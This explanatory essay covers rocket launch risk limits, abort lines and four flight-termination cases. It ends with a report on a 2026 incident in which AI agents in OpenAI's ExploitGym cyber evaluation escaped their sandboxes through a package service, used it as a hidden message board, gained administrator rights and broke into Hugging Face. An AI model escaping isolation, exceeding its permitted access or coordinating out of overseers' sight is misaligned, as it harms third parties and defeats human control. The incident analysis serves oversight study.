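The Army can keep all but one round in a million inside a danger zone because it can own or close the ground a bullet might reach. A rocket bound for orbit can come down almost anywhere along a path thousands of kilometres long, and nobody can close the whole path. The American rule for commercial launches therefore limits the average harm a launch may do to the people who remain under it.

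The rule is Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It merges four older rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches and reentries. All licensing has followed it since March 2026, according to the FAA (2026).

### The limits

The table gives the main limits from *Subpart C—Safety Requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the rule. An operator may launch only if each of these risks is within its limit.

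| Who or what is at risk | What the operator calculates | Limit per launch |
|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole | Expected casualties | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any one member of the public | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Workers on neighbouring operations, as a group | Expected casualties | 2 in 10,000 |
| Any one of those workers | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 100,000 |
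| Aircraft | Probability of a hit by debris that could cause a casualty | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The 1 in 10,000 limit for the public covers the combined risk from falling debris, toxic releases and distant blast effects. It excludes people in aircraft, who have their own limit. The aircraft limit is based on hits rather than casualties, presumably because one piece of debris could bring down an airliner with hundreds of people aboard. Reentry has a separate limit of the same size, so a spacecraft that launches and returns is allowed 1 in 10,000 for each phase.

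The public needs both a group limit and an individual one. If a launch endangered only one person, the group limit alone would allow that person a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury or death, 100 times the individual limit. The individual limit alone would allow a launch to expose a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each, for an average of one casualty per launch. With both limits in place, at most 100 people can face the full individual risk from a launch.

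Military and NASA ranges have their own guide, the Range Commanders Council's Standard 321, *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), which also covers artillery and missile intercepts. Under the standard, ranges should first aim for complete containment, where nothing hazardous leaves the closed area even if the flight goes wrong. A range may accept a calculated risk to people outside only if containment would make the mission impossible. The council says its term "acceptable risks" can be read as "tolerable risks", because no injury is routine.

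Standard 321 is advisory, and a range commander may accept a risk above the criteria if the mission and the national need warrant it. The commander has to understand the extra risk and document the decision, preferably before the flight. Part 450 doesn't let a commercial operator make that choice for itself. The military arrangement is more flexible, but the commander who grants the exception is also responsible for supporting the range's missions.

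### Calculating expected casualties

An analyst lists the ways a rocket can fail and the inhabited areas that its debris could reach after each failure. The expected casualties from debris are then

*E* = Σ (*P* × *R* × *A* × *D*)

where *P* is the probability of the failure, *R* is the probability that debris then reaches the area, *A* is the casualty area and *D* is the number of people per square kilometre. The Σ means that the analyst adds up the results for every combination of failure and area.

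The casualty area is the ground on which the debris would seriously injure or kill anyone present. If a rocket breaks into 100 dangerous pieces and each endangers 10 square metres, the casualty area is 1,000 square metres, or 0.001 square kilometres. Multiplying it by the population density gives the average number of people on that ground.

Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 100 chance of a steering failure, and one such failure in ten drops its debris on a town with 500 people per square kilometre. With the same casualty area, the expected casualties are

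0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 500 = 0.0005

This is one casualty per 2,000 launches on average, or five times the limit.

Suppose the engine also has a 2 in 100 chance of stopping early, and half of those failures drop debris on farmland with two people per square kilometre. That adds 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 2, or 0.00002, for a total of 0.00052. Engine failure is twice as likely as steering failure, but debris hitting the town after a steering failure accounts for 96% of the risk, so improving the engine would hardly help. If a different flight path reduced the chance of debris reaching the town from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the total would fall to 0.00007, which is within the limit.

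Part 450 requires operators to find the largest source of each type of risk and to list the contributions of at least the ten most exposed population centres. Their calculations must allow for where people are at different times, whether they are indoors, and the speed and angle at which each fragment lands. A roof might stop a light fragment but collapse under a heavy one, so the same debris can have different casualty areas in a field and a town.

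### When the failure happens

The average combines how often a rocket fails with how much harm a failure does. To measure the harm alone, an analyst leaves out *P*, which gives the conditional expected casualties, the average number of people a particular failure would seriously injure or kill if it happened. For the steering failure, this is 0.1 × 0.001 × 500, or 0.05.

If engineers made the steering ten times more reliable, the expected casualties from that failure would fall from 0.0005 to 0.00005, which is half the limit. But the conditional figure would still be 0.05, because a steering failure would be just as dangerous to the people in the town if it did happen.

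Part 450 sets separate thresholds for conditional expected casualties in areas the operator does not control. The thresholds apply to every reasonably foreseeable failure in any significant period of flight. The FAA explained in a workshop presentation that a period is significant if it is long enough for a measure such as flight abort to materially reduce the danger.

If the conditional figure is 0.001 or less, the operator doesn't need a flight safety system (the flight termination system and the equipment that tracks the rocket) to guard against a high-consequence event, such as an accident with several casualties. Above 0.001, the operator must be able to abort the flight, unless the FAA agrees that the vehicle has demonstrated enough reliability. Between 0.001 and 0.01, the flight safety system must meet the general standard for safety-critical equipment. Above 0.01, it must be of the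 strictest class, which a rocket that could hit the imagined town would need.

Larson, Ricketson and Wilde (2021) told launch companies in *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development* that not every mission needed a flight safety system any more. A small rocket over an empty ocean might qualify to fly without one.

The separate thresholds matter most for rare disasters. One rocket might fail in one launch out of 100 and cause an average of 0.005 casualties when it does. Another might fail dangerously only once in a million launches, but then hit a stadium and cause 50 casualties. Both average 0.00005 casualties per launch and satisfy the group limit. But the second average depends on a one-in-a-million estimate that nobody could check by flying the rocket. The conditional figure of 50 casualties puts the second rocket well past the threshold for the strictest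 class, regardless of how likely the failure is.

A conditional figure is still an average, so a value of 0.05 could mean one casualty in every 20 failures or 100 casualties in one failure out of 2,000. Standard 321 has additional criteria for catastrophic risk, which the Range Commanders Council stopped calling provisional in the 2023 edition.

Abort lines must keep conditional expected casualties at or below 0.01 when a rocket goes off course. Some applicants thought they had to meet this limit separately for flights that end in an abort and for flights that stray too far to complete a useful mission. A proposal the FAA published on 9 November 2026 would require a single average covering both kinds of flight, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). The proposal isn't in force, and the FAA is accepting comments until 9 December.

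Suppose that 80% of the flights with a certain fault end in an abort, with 0.002 expected casualties each, and the other 20% stray, with 0.03 each. The average is 0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.03, or 0.0076, which is under the limit of 0.01, even though the straying flights alone would be at three times the limit. The single average lets common mild outcomes offset rare bad ones, which is the weakness that conditional figures are supposed to correct. The FAA presents the proposal as a clarification, and one clear method is better than several conflicting ones.

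### Where to draw an abort line

Part 450 calls abort lines, such as Karsch's at White Sands, flight safety limits. The line in the imagined coastal launch allowed for the delay in stopping the rocket and for scattering wreckage. An operator also has to allow for tracking error, so the distance between the line and the people it protects has to be at least

*d* = *e* + *v* × *t* + *s*

where *e* is the tracking error, *v* is the speed at which the predicted impact point is moving towards the people, *t* is the longest likely delay before the engine stops, and *s* is how far debris may land beyond the predicted point.

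Suppose the impact point is heading for the town at two kilometres per second, and the radar may misplace it by one kilometre. The safety officer and the equipment normally need three seconds to act. The analyst adds one more because the rule requires operators to allow for uncertainty in the delay. In those four seconds, the impact point can move eight kilometres after crossing the line.

Debris spreads because the breakup throws pieces in different directions, and because wind and air resistance affect light pieces more than heavy ones. Without wind or air resistance, a fragment thrown sideways at 50 metres per second that takes 100 seconds to fall would land five kilometres to one side. The line therefore has to be 14 kilometres (1 + 8 + 5) from the edge of the town.

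An automatic system on the rocket that needed only half a second would reduce the distance to seven kilometres. The rocket would then have more room to drift without crossing the line, so the operator would be less likely to destroy one that could have recovered. The distance also has to change during the flight, because as a rocket approaches orbital speed, even a small gain in speed moves its impact point a long way.

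The calculation works only while the operator knows where the rocket is. If the tracking data becomes invalid and the rocket could cross an abort line, the flight safety system must end the flight. Suppose the last good reading put the impact point 30 kilometres from the line, and no foreseeable malfunction could move it faster than two kilometres per second. The operator then has 15 seconds to recover the data. After that, the system must end the flight, even if the rocket is healthy and only the tracking has failed.

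Operators also have to set limits for rockets that are still over empty water but can no longer do anything useful. If continuing such a flight would increase the risk to people elsewhere, the operator has to end it before that happens. Under Part 450, collecting data about a failure does not count as a useful mission, so a test programme can't justify continuing the flight by what engineers would learn from it. The same rule might help an AI company when a misbehaving agent is producing interesting logs.

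Ending a flight can increase the danger. If a rocket's impact point is about to cross an island, it might clear the island in a few seconds, while breaking up the rocket at that moment could scatter debris on the people there. Operators must therefore avoid abort lines that would make ending the flight riskier for the public than letting it continue. They must also check the rocket's condition before any period when many more people are exposed, and abort if a critical measurement is outside its expected range.

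At present, an operator can stop using abort to protect against high-consequence events only if the conditions for stopping hold for the rest of the flight. Another of the November proposals would apply those conditions to one phase at a time, as Jspace News explains. An operator could switch the abort system off for a phase in which it would not help, then switch it on again. This might prevent some accidental aborts, but it would also add the risk that someone or something fails to switch the system back on.

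### Who gives the command

Part 450 does not require an outside authority like the Air Force officer who had the power to destroy NASA's rockets at Cape Canaveral. The operator appoints a mission director, who gives final approval to proceed, and a safety official with direct access to the director. The safety official may examine every part of the operation and independently monitor whether it follows the rules. The director must make sure all of the official's concerns are addressed. The operator also decides which positions may give an abort command.

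The arrangement could leave the decision to end a flight with people whose employer would lose the rocket. The main protection is that the rules leave them little discretion. The operator must explain its abort lines in its licence application, and the flight safety system must end the flight when valid data show that the rocket has crossed one.

Government test ranges are stricter about who controls the termination equipment. Under standard 319, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), range safety staff operate the termination consoles during the countdown and flight. The organisation testing the rocket may not activate any part of the termination system without their approval.

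### Building a reliable stop

Standard 319 mostly covers how that equipment can fail. No single failure may prevent it from working, so rockets usually carry two complete sets of most of the parts. Each set has its own battery, cables and connectors. Engineers mount the two sets as far apart as they can, for example on opposite sides of the rocket, and in different orientations where possible. Otherwise the fire or shock that sent the rocket off course might disable both.

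The termination receiver should send its command directly to the devices that arm the charges, so that the command does not depend on another computer. For some pilotless aircraft, the council accepts the ordinary control link as a backup, but that link must not be able to override the independent system. If a rocket terminates its flight automatically, the tracking equipment it relies on must also survive a failing flight.

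Once termination starts, it must be irrevocable. It must disable every engine that could still carry part of the rocket to a protected area, including the engine of a stage that separated too early. The system usually has to disperse liquid propellant, but must not detonate it. Even in the worst wind, the debris must not endanger a protected area. No single failure may trigger the system in a way that creates an unacceptable danger, since crews may be working beside the rocket at the time.

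Engineers test each design under harsher conditions than they expect in flight, check the individual parts before accepting them, and test the whole system again before launch. For safety-critical software, Part 450 also requires testing by a team independent of the developers.

In the strictest class, the equipment on the rocket must have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, and any part of the system on the ground must separately meet the same figure. A reliability of 0.999 means the equipment works 999 times in 1,000. The 95% describes the strength of the evidence. Equipment any less reliable would have less than a 5% chance of producing results this good.

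To show a reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need 2,995 tests without a failure, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 0.05. Few programmes could afford that many full tests of a system that blows up a rocket. The Range Commanders Council instead considers the requirement met if the system complies with the standard's design and testing rules. A risk calculation that uses the 0.999 figure therefore relies partly on a judgement that equipment built this way will be reliable enough.

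For the imagined town, a stop that works 999 times in 1,000 cuts expected casualties from 0.0005 to 0.0000005, if debris from a stopped rocket always misses the town. This is 1/200 of the limit.

The proviso matters a good deal. If stopping the rocket still left 1% of the original risk, because the abort line was slightly too close to the town, that would add about 0.000005 expected casualties, ten times as much as failures of the stop itself. A shared weakness would be worse. If one steering failure in 20 also disabled the stop, the expected casualties would be at least 0.000025, 50 times the figure calculated from the stop's reliability alone. After a certain point, moving the line or separating the cables reduces the risk more than making the parts more reliable.

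### New rockets and larger numbers of flights

The probability of failure is usually the least certain number in the calculation. Even if a new rocket flew ten times without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the same 95% confidence. Supporting the 1% in the example would take 299 flights without a failure.

For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, Part 450 requires the estimate to account for every earlier flight of vehicles developed and launched in similar circumstances. A company with a new rocket must therefore consider how other companies' new rockets performed, however confident its own engineers are. After two flights, the estimate must include the vehicle's own record. That record must count a fault as a failure if it could have sent debris outside the normal flight area, on that mission or a similar later one, even if the rocket reached orbit.

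A better estimate may still be wrong, so it matters which protections depend on it. Suppose the chance of a steering failure is really 30%. The expected casualties become 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015, which is 150 times the limit. But the expected casualties given a failure are still 0.05, so the rocket would need the strictest class of flight safety system under either estimate. If that system works 999 times in 1,000 and the debris then misses the town, the expected casualties fall to 0.000015, which is within the limit even though the operator underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of 30.

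The casualty area and the spread of debris are also uncertain. Operators must account for all known sources of uncertainty, and their methods must give results that match past accidents and tests or are more cautious. After each flight, they must compare what happened with what they assumed and resolve any inconsistencies before the vehicle flies again.

The limits apply to one launch at a time, as a limit on one AI run would, so none of this limits the total risk from many launches. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035. If each carried the maximum allowed risk of 1 in 10,000, an average of one member of the public a year would be a casualty. Most flights presumably stay well below the limit. Still, the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommends risk criteria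 under which no public casualties would be statistically expected for many years, and with that many flights the present limit would no longer guarantee this.

The FAA used to allow at most 6,412 aircraft in any 12 months to cross the outer parts of the hazard areas around launches and reentries. With this cap, the agency had 95% confidence that falling debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*). The FAA removed the cap in June 2026, but aircraft still may not enter the most dangerous parts of these areas.

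The old figures are consistent with a risk of about one fatal accident in ten million crossings. At 6,412 crossings a year, there would be about 513,000 over 80 years, with a 5% chance of at least one fatal accident. Ten times as many crossings, at the same risk per crossing, would raise that chance to about 40%.

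## Four rocket flights and the decision to terminate

An operator can calculate abort lines months before a launch, but a person or computer still has to apply them during the flight, using whatever data arrive. Four flights between 2017 and 2023 show how much the results can vary. In New Zealand, safety officials ended the flight of a healthy Electron rocket. In French Guiana, officials let an Ariane 5 that was 20 degrees off course fly past a town, and on a later flight they waited more than a minute before sending a destruct command to a Vega that had already broken in two. In Texas, an onboard computer gave the destruct command on Starship, but the rocket held together for most of a minute afterward.

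### Electron: a healthy rocket without data

Rocket Lab, a company that launches small satellites, first flew its Electron rocket in May 2017, from the Mahia Peninsula in New Zealand. Four minutes after lift-off, when the rocket was 224 kilometres up, a contractor's ground equipment temporarily lost contact with it. A time-out rule required range safety officials to end the flight if their data stopped for too long, so they sent a command that cut the engines. The rocket broke up over the Southern Ocean as it fell back into the atmosphere, according to the NZ Herald.

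Electron had been flying normally. Rocket Lab said in a statement reported by SpaceNews that other data, including some from its own receivers, showed the rocket on course for orbit when the officials ended the flight.

The contractor's equipment turned the rocket's radio signals into the data the officials used. SpaceTech Asia reported that the contractor had failed to switch on forward error correction, which uses extra digits added by the sender to repair mistakes in the received message. The simplest version sends every digit three times, and the receiver takes the majority. If radio noise corrupts one digit in 100, a 100-digit message arrives intact only 37% of the time, but sending each digit three times raises that to 97%. Real systems use codes that need fewer extra digits. Without the correction, there was "extensive corruption of received position data", a phrase quoted in Space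 Launch Schedule's *It's a Test*.

To someone who depends on that data, a healthy rocket with a broken data link can look much like one that has blown up or lost control. Clark (2017), in *Rocket Lab finishes test flight inquiry, plans second launch later this year*, called the termination command premature. That fairly describes what happened to the rocket, but the officials could hardly have made a better decision with the information they had. Guessing that Electron was fine would have been correct, but officials who guess will eventually be wrong about a rocket heading for a town.

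The company still lost its first chance to reach orbit because of the termination. Space Launch Schedule puts the cost of an Electron launch at $6 million. The company's engineers then spent two months investigating, according to eCommerceNews New Zealand, and examined more than 25,000 channels of data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017). Peter Beck, the chief executive, blamed "an incorrect tick box", but pointed out that the flight had tested the termination system along with nearly everything else.

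A longer time-out would prevent some of these losses. Suppose data dropouts last three seconds on average, and the chance of recovering the data is the same in every second. A five-second time-out would then end about 19% of the flights that had a dropout, and a 15-second time-out would end fewer than 1%. But if the rocket's impact point can move at two kilometres per second, the extra ten seconds require another 20 kilometres of empty ground or water.

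False stops also become a larger share of all stops as rockets improve. Suppose one flight in 50 goes dangerously off course, and a data fault leads the safety staff to stop one healthy flight in 100. Over 5,000 flights, they would stop 100 dangerous rockets and 49 healthy ones. If engineers reduced dangerous flights to one in 1,000, the staff would stop five dangerous rockets and about 50 healthy ones over the same number of flights. The safety system would be working as before, but about nine stops in ten would be mistakes, and the people paying for the rockets would probably ask for a looser rule.

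A better remedy is a second source of data. If two sources each failed on one flight in 100 for unrelated reasons, both would fail on only one flight in 10,000. The Electron launch had a good second source, but part of it belonged to Rocket Lab, which stood to lose the rocket. Safety staff could still use a company's data if they had checked the equipment themselves and agreed before the flight on when to rely on it. Without such an agreement, they would have to take the company's word just when it most wanted them to hold off on terminating the flight.

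Defense Daily reported that Rocket Lab called the fix simple and said it had put corrective procedures in place. The finding that the rocket was working properly came from Rocket Lab, which built it and had a commercial reason to say so. But the FAA, which had licensed the launch, oversaw the investigation.

### Ariane 5: twenty degrees off course

On 25 January 2018, an Ariane 5 took off from the Guiana Space Centre, Europe's launch site in French Guiana, carrying two communications satellites. The flight, VA241, should have gone almost due east over the Atlantic. From the first seconds it went about 20 degrees too far south, which took it close to the town of Kourou. The range safety staff did not destroy it. After 9 minutes and 26 seconds, controllers lost contact because the tracking stations further along the route were pointing at the wrong part of the sky, according to Seradata's *Arianespace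 knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* (2018). The satellites were later found in good condition, in an orbit tilted 20 degrees to the equator instead of 3.

Arianespace (2018), which operated the rocket, published the findings of an independent inquiry four weeks after the launch. A rocket's inertial units measure every turn it makes from a known starting direction. This mission needed an alignment value of 70 degrees, but the specification gave 90, the usual value for flights to this kind of orbit, so every direction the units calculated was wrong by 20 degrees. Seradata explains that the mission needed the unusual value because the rocket had to release one satellite at right angles to its direction of travel. The standard checks before launch did not catch the mistake.

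Nothing on the rocket was broken, so its own measurements looked excellent, but the range safety staff had better information. The most detailed public reconstruction is Spaceflight101's *Figuring out the Ariane 5 VA241 Anomaly*, an outside analysis that describes itself as non-authoritative and invites corrections. It draws on a 2017 paper by H. Poussin and colleagues about the safety officers at the Guiana Space Centre. One officer watches the rocket's condition, and a deputy watches its path. A chief safety officer compares the path with the permitted corridor and is the only one who may destroy the rocket. A fourth officer is on standby to replace any of them. They sit in a small room fully independent of the main control centre.

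For the first 80 seconds, their display of the rocket's path used data from three radars and a set of sensors separate from the rocket's guidance. Spaceflight101 estimates that the display would have shown the error within 15 seconds of lift-off, and that the deputy and the chief would have known about it within 30. The officer watching the rocket's condition would have had no problems to report. The rocket could be terminated safely only within the first 40 seconds. Photographs taken from the beach at Kourou indicate that the rocket was almost overhead at 78 seconds, at a height of about 18 kilometres.

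Managers and guests in the main control room seem to have known much less. About eight minutes into the flight, the marker on the public webcast's world map moved back to the planned path, as though the rocket had corrected itself. According to Spaceflight101, the radars near the launch site could probably no longer track the rocket, and the map had switched to the rocket's own navigation data, which showed a perfect flight. A range that relied only on such data could not have detected this error at any point in the flight. An AI agent's own report of which systems it has accessed would be poor evidence for the same reason.

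### Why nobody destroyed it

Bastien Lachaud, an opposition member of the French parliament, raised the matter with the government in February 2018. In *Fiabilité du lanceur Ariane*, he said that the rocket had flown over Kourou, which had never happened before. Frédérique Vidal, the research minister, denied that it had flown over the town. She accepted that it had come closer than on earlier launches, but said that it was working perfectly and had therefore never endangered the local population.

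Her first claim fits Spaceflight101's estimate that the path came no closer to the town than 1.1 kilometres. Her second claim is harder to accept. CNES, the French space agency, which is responsible for safety at the site, defines the flight corridor as the zone where a rocket endangers nobody even if it has to be destroyed. The corridor exists because a rocket that is working perfectly may fail a second later. If the Ariane 5 had developed a new fault at 78 seconds, it could have dropped burning wreckage on or near Kourou.

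People on the water were also at risk, even without a second fault. The two boosters should have dropped into a closed area of sea about 110 by 60 kilometres, centred 545 kilometres from the launch site. Turning the path by 20 degrees moves that centre by about 190 kilometres, so the boosters must have come down in water that nobody had closed.

Neither Arianespace's summary of the inquiry nor the European Space Agency's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018) discusses the range safety officers' decision. Advanced Television's *Bad Ariane launch fed by wrong data* says that the investigators found no danger to Kourou, but neither official document includes that finding. The day after the inquiry reported, Seradata noted that people in the area were still worried that nobody had tried to destroy the rocket.

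One possible explanation is that the rocket left its corridor without reaching the line that protects the town. Spaceflight101 puts that line at a heading of about 113 degrees and the rocket's heading at 112.4 degrees, give or take 0.6. If this is right, the officers had almost no margin left, and the estimate isn't precise enough to show that they had any. Spaceflight101's *A Bizarre Failure Scenario Emerges for Ariane 5 Mission Anomaly* suggests another explanation, which is that the rocket was healthy and neither it nor its impact point would cross land further along the route.

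The officers may also have decided that destroying the rocket had become the more dangerous choice. If we ignore air resistance and the rocket's upward speed, wreckage takes about a minute to fall from 18 kilometres. A piece thrown sideways at 50 metres per second would travel three kilometres in that time, easily far enough to reach the town. The air would slow a heavy piece, but wind could carry a light one further. After the first 40 seconds, letting a working rocket leave the area was quite possibly the safest choice.

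That would not explain the first 40 seconds. According to the Poussin paper, as quoted by Spaceflight101, the safety officer sends the termination command if the rocket crosses the limit of the safety corridor. Spaceflight101 also cites a permitted range of headings that ends at 93.5 degrees, far short of the heading this rocket took. Either the officers did not follow the rule as the paper describes it, or they were using a second limit nearer the town. Without their own account of the decision, it isn't possible to tell which, or whether they should have terminated the flight.

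The published remedies aimed to prevent the error. Arianespace said it had added consistency checks on the data used to prepare a mission. ESA described checks on the few values that the simulated flight before each launch cannot test. Lachaud had said staff checked the flight programme only once instead of the usual twice, while Arianespace and the rocket's manufacturer insisted their procedures had not changed. Vidal said her ministry and CNES were also looking at ways to strengthen safety measures for later launches.

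Better checks make another wrong heading less likely, but safety officers probably also need a separate written rule for a healthy rocket in the wrong place. The officers on VA241 had perhaps 25 seconds between seeing the error and the end of the safe period.

### Vega: waiting 78 seconds

A year and a half later, on 10 July 2019, the range safety staff at the same site did send the command, to a Vega, a smaller European rocket. ESA's *Vega flight VV15* (2019) gives the inquiry's timeline of the loss.

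| Time after lift-off | Event |
|---|---|
| 130.85 s | A sudden, violent event in the second-stage motor breaks the rocket into two main parts |
| 135 s | The upper part begins to leave the planned path |
| 213 s | Range safety staff send the destruct command, and the rocket's data confirm that it worked |
| 314 s | Ground stations stop receiving signals from the rocket |

The inquiry found that the most likely cause was a failure of the front dome of the second-stage motor under heat and mechanical stress. It judged it unlikely that the motor's own destruct system had gone off by accident. The flight harmed no one and damaged no property. ESA announced plans to verify the findings, correct the equipment and processes concerned, and resume flights in early 2020.

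The command came 78 seconds after the rocket began to leave its path. ESA says that the staff followed the safety procedures in force, but it does not explain why those procedures led to a command at that moment. An officer may have to react within three or four seconds, but that limit applies to a rocket whose engine is pushing its impact point towards people. At two kilometres per second, that point would move 156 kilometres in 78 seconds.

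The impact point of a rocket without thrust hardly moves. The upper part of the Vega had separated from the motor that had been driving it, and its own main motor was presumably not yet burning. If so, it would have landed in much the same place in the Atlantic whether the staff acted at 140 seconds or at 213.

Waiting can even make the stop safer, because a later break-up gives the fragments less time to spread. At a sideways speed of 50 metres per second, and again ignoring the air, a 78-second delay keeps each fragment about four kilometres closer to the centre. The staff can also use the time to confirm that the data are right, which nobody managed to do for Electron.

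The staff still had a reason to send the command eventually, because the upper part of the rocket carried a third-stage motor full of solid propellant. If that motor had ignited, the impact point would have started to move again. They also could not wait indefinitely. By 314 seconds the ground had lost the rocket's signals. A command sent after that might not have reached the rocket, and nobody on the ground could have confirmed the result.

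Officers can therefore wait as long as they know that the impact point is well inside the limits, that no foreseeable fault could carry it out before they can act, and that the command link still works. A rocket may also fall harmlessly into the ocean when an officer waits because it might recover, without knowing where it would land, so the good result alone doesn't prove that the Vega staff were right. The better evidence is that they followed a procedure written before the flight.

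### Letting the rocket decide

On these three flights, people on the ground could end the flight. In autonomous flight termination, equipment on the rocket applies the abort criteria itself. Engineers load it with the abort lines and other rules before launch. During the flight, it calculates the rocket's position and speed from its own sensors, predicts the impact point and compares that point with the abort lines many times a second. If the rocket breaks a rule, the equipment fires the termination devices.

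An onboard system reacts faster and doesn't need a radio link to receive the termination command, which helps when the rocket is far from the launch site. A fault like the one on Electron would not have affected it, because the position data would never have passed through the contractor's equipment.

Some rockets combine both methods. Euronews' *Neutralisation protocol* (2026) describes how CNES engineers still follow the Ariane 6 in real time and can destroy it to protect people. According to ESA's *Ariane 6* (2026), they can do this until the main stage separates, when onboard software takes over. If the rocket then strays in a way its rules class as unsafe, the software either directs it into the ocean or, if it is safe to do so, keeps it in orbit. By then, the rocket may be going fast enough that staying in orbit is the safest option.

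An onboard system is limited to the rules that engineers gave it. Ariane 5 flight VA241 flew on the wrong heading because its inertial units were misaligned. An onboard system that took its position from those units would have calculated that the rocket was on course and done nothing. With an independent satellite navigation receiver, it would have detected the error within seconds. But a simple rule to destroy the rocket whenever it crossed the corridor's edge might have scattered wreckage over Kourou if the crossing came late. The engineers would have had to anticipate a healthy rocket on the wrong heading and decide at what point destroying it becomes worse than letting it go.

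They would also have had to plan for a rocket that breaks in two, like the Vega, since a computer on one half may have no way to stop the other. The people who load the abort lines can make the same kind of mistake as the people who left 90 degrees in a specification that needed 70, and on an automatic system there may be nobody with time to notice.

People are better than automatic systems at recognising a situation no one foresaw, but they hesitate, and colleagues can talk them into waiting. An automatic stop for an AI run would have the same trade-off. It could act before the next command ran, but it would detect only the dangers its designers had described.

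### Starship: a command without a prompt effect

SpaceX's Starship carried an autonomous destruct system when it took off from Boca Chica, Texas, on 20 April 2023. The launch pad's foundation failed during lift-off and threw debris and sand into the air. The rocket left its expected path as it climbed, and the system issued a destruct command. The rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay", as the FAA put it in a letter to the company that September. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, put the delay at nearly a minute (Fortune, 2023).

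Fortune describes this as a delay in the command itself, but the FAA says in its letter that the delay came after the system had activated. A late command would suggest that the rules or the computer were too slow. If the command came on time, the fault was in whatever was supposed to break up the rocket. The FAA's version is more reliable because the agency oversaw the investigation and reviewed the final report. The FAA does not explain in the letter why the rocket held together.

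On this account, the system's new automatic decision-making worked, but destroying a large rocket quickly was still a problem. Norris Gray's crews at Cape Canaveral could only hope that their untested charges would work. SpaceX had far more money, but it still discovered the delay only during a flight.

A delay of this length can make an abort line useless. The line for the imagined town allowed the impact point to move eight kilometres before the engines stopped. If the engines ran for 50 seconds after the command, the impact point would move 100 kilometres, across the town and well beyond it. A reliability figure such as 999 in 1,000 therefore means little without a time limit for the stop, because an engineer might count the late breakup as a success even though it came too late to protect the people in the town.

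Onboard decisions make this easier to overlook. An abort line drawn for a faster reaction lies closer to people, so it depends more heavily on the charges working without delay. Engineers should measure the whole interval from when the rocket breaks a rule to when it can no longer move its impact point. Testers who stop an AI agent face a similar problem, since a program the agent started on another machine may keep running after the agent has stopped.

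SpaceX's final report listed 63 corrective actions, including changes to the rocket to prevent leaks and fires, a stronger launch pad, and more analysis and testing of the termination system and other safety-critical parts. The FAA accepted the report and closed the investigation. But the FAA (2023) said this did not mean launches could resume immediately. The licence had covered a single launch, so the company had to apply to change it and show that it had made the corrections. SpaceX said it had already upgraded the termination system, according to Fortune.

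In the table, "wrong" describes what the stop did to a healthy rocket and is no criticism of the officials, who followed their procedure.

| Result | Flight | What happened | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong stop | Electron, 2017 | Officials lost their data and ended a healthy flight | About 4 minutes after lift-off |
| Missed stop (disputed) | Ariane 5 VA241, 2018 | Officers let a healthy rocket pass close to a town on the wrong heading | Off course from the first seconds |
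| Correct stop | Vega VV15, 2019 | Staff destroyed what remained of a broken rocket | 78 seconds after it began to leave its path |
| Stop without prompt effect | Starship, 2023 | The onboard system gave the command, but the rocket held together | Nearly a minute from command to break-up |

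## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

People had only minutes to decide in each of those four flights, but OpenAI had weeks. In late May 2026, one of its teams saw AI agents getting around the isolation of the company's research systems. Responders did not begin to shut down the main evaluation involved until 19 July, nearly eight weeks later. By then, agents from that evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Hugging Face had locked them out without knowing whose they were.

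### The evaluation

ExploitGym is a set of 898 cyber tasks, introduced in a paper that Willison (2026) dates to 11 May. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to turn the weakness into a working attack that captures a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote the report with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and received no payment except free use of its models for the analysis.

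OpenAI ran each attempt in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection and intended the agents to work separately. The agents had to install software, so OpenAI gave them a shared internal service that fetched packages from the internet and kept copies. The sandboxes therefore had outbound access from the start, although OpenAI intended it only for packages. Agents got past the isolation by exploiting flaws in the service.

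In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the evaluation without its products' cyber filters. The agents also lacked two protections that customers' agents have: standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they run. A capability test needs the filters off, but there is less reason to leave out the other two protections. An instruction to leave other people's computers alone does not make an agent worse at attacking its assigned target, and a reviewing model could allow attacks on that target while blocking attacks on anything else.

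### Warnings before the breach

The first warnings came during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking for it. Other agents found the note and began using the service as a message board. On 26 May, agents used the service to reach the internet, partly with the help of information on the board. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI does not explain what the team did about it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) accepts that OpenAI should have responded sooner to some early signals.

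On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a Saturday, a security tool raised an alert about probing of the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. OpenAI says the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

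This looks like the best chance OpenAI missed. The responders had identified the right evaluation and much of what was wrong with it. OpenAI does not explain why they gave the advice they did, but it is only now developing a list of agent behaviours that require escalation, so the responders probably had no abort criteria to apply. Steinhoff had a stake in his missile at White Sands, but nothing suggests that the responders had one in the evaluation's results.

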